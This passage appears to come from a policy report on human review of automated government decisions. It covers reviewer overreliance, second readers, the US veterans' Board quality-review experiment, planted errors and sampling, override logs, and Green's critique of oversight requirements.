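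People may also become too sceptical of the AI. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje et al., 2026) found that delaying the AI's input and showing it selectively reduced overreliance, but that people also disregarded correct advice more often. This matters most when the system is accurate. Suppose 500 of 10,000 results are wrong. If answering before they see the AI's result leads reviewers to correct another 15 per cent of the wrong results but also to overturn another 1 per cent of the correct ones, they fix 75 more errors and create 95 new ones.

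An agency could avoid some of this harm by treating a disagreement between the reviewer and the software as a reason to look further, for example by phoning the claimant, instead of automatically accepting either answer. But this would do little for the woman with the protected address if the reviewer sees the empty field and reaches the same wrong conclusion as the software.

A lighter method is to show the reviewer the result with only part of the explanation, so that they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two studies, with 264 and 210 participants, in which partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. The participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar, so everything they needed was on the screen.

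It is also unclear how long the benefit of answering first lasts. A reviewer who finds day after day that the software was right may start to treat answering first as a formality. An online trial registered for the summer of 2026, *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, addresses part of this question. One group receives helpful AI advice on two cases and the other receives none. Everyone then answers a third case unaided before seeing plausible but misleading advice. The trial tests whether the group that received helpful advice moves further towards the misleading advice.

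### A second reader

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights. The second reviewer can either check the first reviewer's decision or judge the case without seeing that decision. The second method takes more work but prevents the first opinion from influencing the second.

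A second reviewer from a different background, such as someone who has worked with victims of violence, may add more than another experienced benefits officer. If one reviewer notices 60 of every 100 wrong results, and a second has an independent 60 per cent chance of noticing each one, together they notice 84. But colleagues usually have the same training and see the same file. If 30 of the errors involve facts that neither would think to look for, and each independently notices 60 of the other 70, together they notice only about 69.

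Some evidence supports peer review. Ho, Marcus and Ray cite a field study in which health inspectors visited premises together and reviewed each other's work, which appeared to make inspections more accurate and consistent. They warn that peer review slows the work and that colleagues may approve each other's errors if they misunderstand a policy in the same way.

### The veterans' appeals experiment

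The largest test of a second reader took place at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, whose judges decide disputes about veterans' benefits. For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly selected 5 to 10 per cent of its judges' draft decisions for quality review. Full-time staff lawyers read these drafts. If they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so the judge could correct the error before issuing the decision.

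The lawyers read drafts chosen at random, so a difference between the reviewed and unreviewed decisions could be attributed to the review. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, used data on nearly 600,000 cases and found no appreciable effect. Veterans appealed against reviewed decisions as often as unreviewed ones, and the higher court reversed them or sent them back just as often.

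The reviewers were experienced lawyers, but they applied a very lenient standard. For over a decade, the Board reported that between 91 and 95 per cent of its decisions were accurate, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho works. Yet when veterans appealed decisions in which the reviewers had found no error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them. The Board used the accuracy figure to show Congress how well it was doing, and stricter reviewers would have made the Board look worse. David Ames, one of the researchers, who had run the review office, said that it had wasted talented lawyers on producing "an essentially arbitrary number".

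Like other reversal rates, the three-quarters figure is not an error rate. The experiment also could not measure any benefit that reached all decisions equally, such as judges taking more care because any draft might be selected. And people, not software, wrote the drafts. The experiment is still strong evidence that a second reader can achieve almost nothing if the agency measures its own performance by how few errors that reader finds.

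The Board did not fully solve the problems with the quality of its decisions. It decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018, and still reported 94 per cent accuracy, according to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*. In *VA Disability Benefits*, Curda (2023) testified for the federal audit office that reviewers counted only errors they considered "undebatable", and that a judge could decide not to correct them. Over three years, the court had sent back about 80 per cent of the decisions that veterans appealed, often because the Board had not explained them adequately. The Board had not fully analysed the causes.

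### Planted errors and random samples

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests exercises for people who review automated decisions, similar to those used in airport security. There, software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags at unpredictable moments and immediately tells staff whether they spotted them.

Planted errors measure how many errors reviewers catch, and they may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. If one result in 100 is wrong, adding ten planted errors to every 100 files raises the share of files with an error from 1% to 10%. In Wolfe's luggage experiment, the same increase roughly halved the share of objects that volunteers missed. Whether officials would improve as much is unknown, and they would have 10% more files to read. The office must make sure that no planted decision reaches a real claimant.

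Random samples can reveal errors that nobody thought to plant. The EDPS gives 10 per cent of the logs as an example of a sampling rate, but a fixed percentage is a poor guide. If a share *p* of decisions is correct and staff check *n* of them, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

The sample size needed to estimate an error rate hardly depends on the total number of decisions, provided that total is much larger than the sample. If 90 per cent of decisions are correct, a sample of about 140 gives a margin of error of five percentage points whether the agency makes 6,000 decisions a month or 600,000. Detecting rare errors requires a larger sample. If staff check 300 decisions and find no errors, the true error rate could still be 1 per cent, which is 10,000 wrong decisions in a million.

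An agency can get more from the same effort by sampling some kinds of case more heavily, such as claims with blank fields. Ho, Marcus and Ray caution that officials may then take more care over those cases and less over the rest. A more basic limitation, according to the EDPS, is that sampling normally happens after decisions have taken effect. Sampling helps people outside the sample only if the agency looks for the cause of each error.

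### Learning from overrides

A log of overrides can show where software keeps going wrong, but only if someone analyses it. The Social Security Administration has done this with appeals. By the early 2000s it had noticed that its appeals body kept sending cases back to judges for much the same reasons, and that this hardly changed what the judges did. The appeals body then gave codes to 156 types of error, so staff could see which offices and issues produced the most errors. Some errors came from unclear policy, which the agency could clarify for everyone.

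An agency could code the reasons for overrides in the same way. If 40 officials each override one refusal because of a protected address, none of them may see a pattern, but the log would show 40 cases with the same code. This mainly requires a good case-management system and time for officials to choose a code. The agency would also need a free-text field because a list of codes, like any other form, can omit the reason that applies.

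The agency should not reward a particular override rate. The EDPS suggests override frequency as one performance measure, but reviewers can meet a target by changing trivial results. Its proposal that reviewers be able to pause the whole system without reprisal seems more useful. A reviewer who finds the same fault in three files could then stop the software before it repeats the fault.

### One successful appeal for everyone

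Most of these changes help only people whose cases a reviewer sees. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) argue that fair process in American civil courts must cover how courts design their procedures as well as the opportunities open to people who can use them. For a benefits agency, this could mean a duty to search for everyone affected whenever an appeal reveals a faulty rule.

The amount of work needed to correct affected claims depends on the fault. If software used the wrong income limit, the agency can recalculate every affected claim automatically. If 5,000 people need an official to look at their files for 20 minutes each, the work takes about 1,670 hours, or roughly a year for one official. That is much less work than 5,000 separate appeals, but an agency that must also pay the arrears may prefer not to look for affected claims, so an outside body would have to check that it has done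 so.

American veterans' law has moved a little toward handling similar cases together. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that in August 2018 the veterans' court accepted that it could hear class actions about system-wide problems. A later bill, described in testimony by the Congressional Research Service (2024), would let the Board of Veterans' Appeals group appeals that raise substantially similar questions. Grouping saves work and makes the results more consistent, but it covers only people who have already appealed.

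### AI tools for reviewers and appellants

Software can also check the reviewer's work. Social Security judges can upload a draft decision to a tool called Insight, which looks for more than 30 possible problems. It can flag a citation to a regulation that doesn't exist, or a finding that a claimant can do a job that the draft's own description of their disability rules out. The agency associated the tool with faster work and fewer errors, but Ho, Marcus and Ray note that there was no rigorous evaluation. Insight checks only the draft, so it cannot detect that the judge overlooked a medical report.

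A newer language model could compare a draft refusal with the whole file and might flag a letter that contradicts it. It could not find a fact that nobody had recorded, but it could suggest a question to ask the claimant. The child protection trial, in which a tool helped mainly with complex referrals, is one of the few field tests of software with real officials. AI tools gave bad advice to people who complained to the European Ombudsman, and they could mislead appellants too.

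### Does human review make bad systems acceptable?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, objects to relying on reviewers at all. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms, although most research suggests that people cannot do so reliably. Requiring human review then makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

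One of Green's examples is a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed poor investigative work, though the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The case shows how blame shifts to staff, but it is weaker evidence that the police would have rejected the system without a promise of human checks.

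Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing any use of an algorithm. Some uses would be banned. Whether other uses were justified would depend on how far the algorithm can be trusted and how much discretion the decision needs.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
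| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit |

An agency that wants people to oversee an algorithm would have to show that they can do so, in experiments first with members of the public and then with officials. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology. The European Data Protection Supervisor has also recommended public evaluation and approval before deployment, in addition to human review.

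The table sorts decisions by type, but any type can include an unusual case. Even if housing benefit needs little discretion and has accurate software, which would put it in the box for algorithms, the woman with the protected address still needs a person. Tests before launch are also unlikely to include cases that nobody foresaw. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, rather than facts, such as why a claimant left a field empty.

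Removing reviewers would leave people like her worse off. A reviewer who corrects only one wrong refusal in five still helps the person whose refusal is corrected, often months before a tribunal could. Green also opposes simply removing human oversight, so the disagreement is mainly about the conditions under which an agency should be allowed to automate. His strongest point is that an agency should have to prove its reviewers catch errors before relying on them. The veterans' Board employed reviewers for years without such proof.

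### Better software or more review?

The agency might prevent more errors by spending some of its reviewer budget on the software instead. The EDPS writes that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until its designers have fixed it.

Suppose software makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 decisions, and three faulty rules cause 600 of them. Correcting the rules removes those 600 errors permanently. If officials instead spend four minutes reviewing each decision and correct 27 per cent of the errors, they need about 6,700 hours to fix 270 errors, or 25 hours per error. After the rules are corrected, the same review would fix only 108 of the remaining 400 errors, at 62 hours per error. Checking every decision would then be hard to justify, and the agency would do better to spend those hours on people who object or whose cases look unusual.

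How much better rules would help depends on how many errors a few rules cause. If three rules caused only 50 of 1,000 errors and the other 950 all had different causes, improving those rules would achieve little. An agency can find out by thoroughly investigating a random sample of decisions, including by talking to the claimants, and recording the cause of every error.

An agency could compare the options in a trial, with the same budget for each. It would randomly assign claims to one of three groups: the existing software with reviewers, improved software alone, or improved software with reviewers who have fewer cases and more time. Independent investigators who did not know which group a claim was in would determine the right result. They would need to include enough unusual cases to detect a difference between the groups, and report those cases separately.
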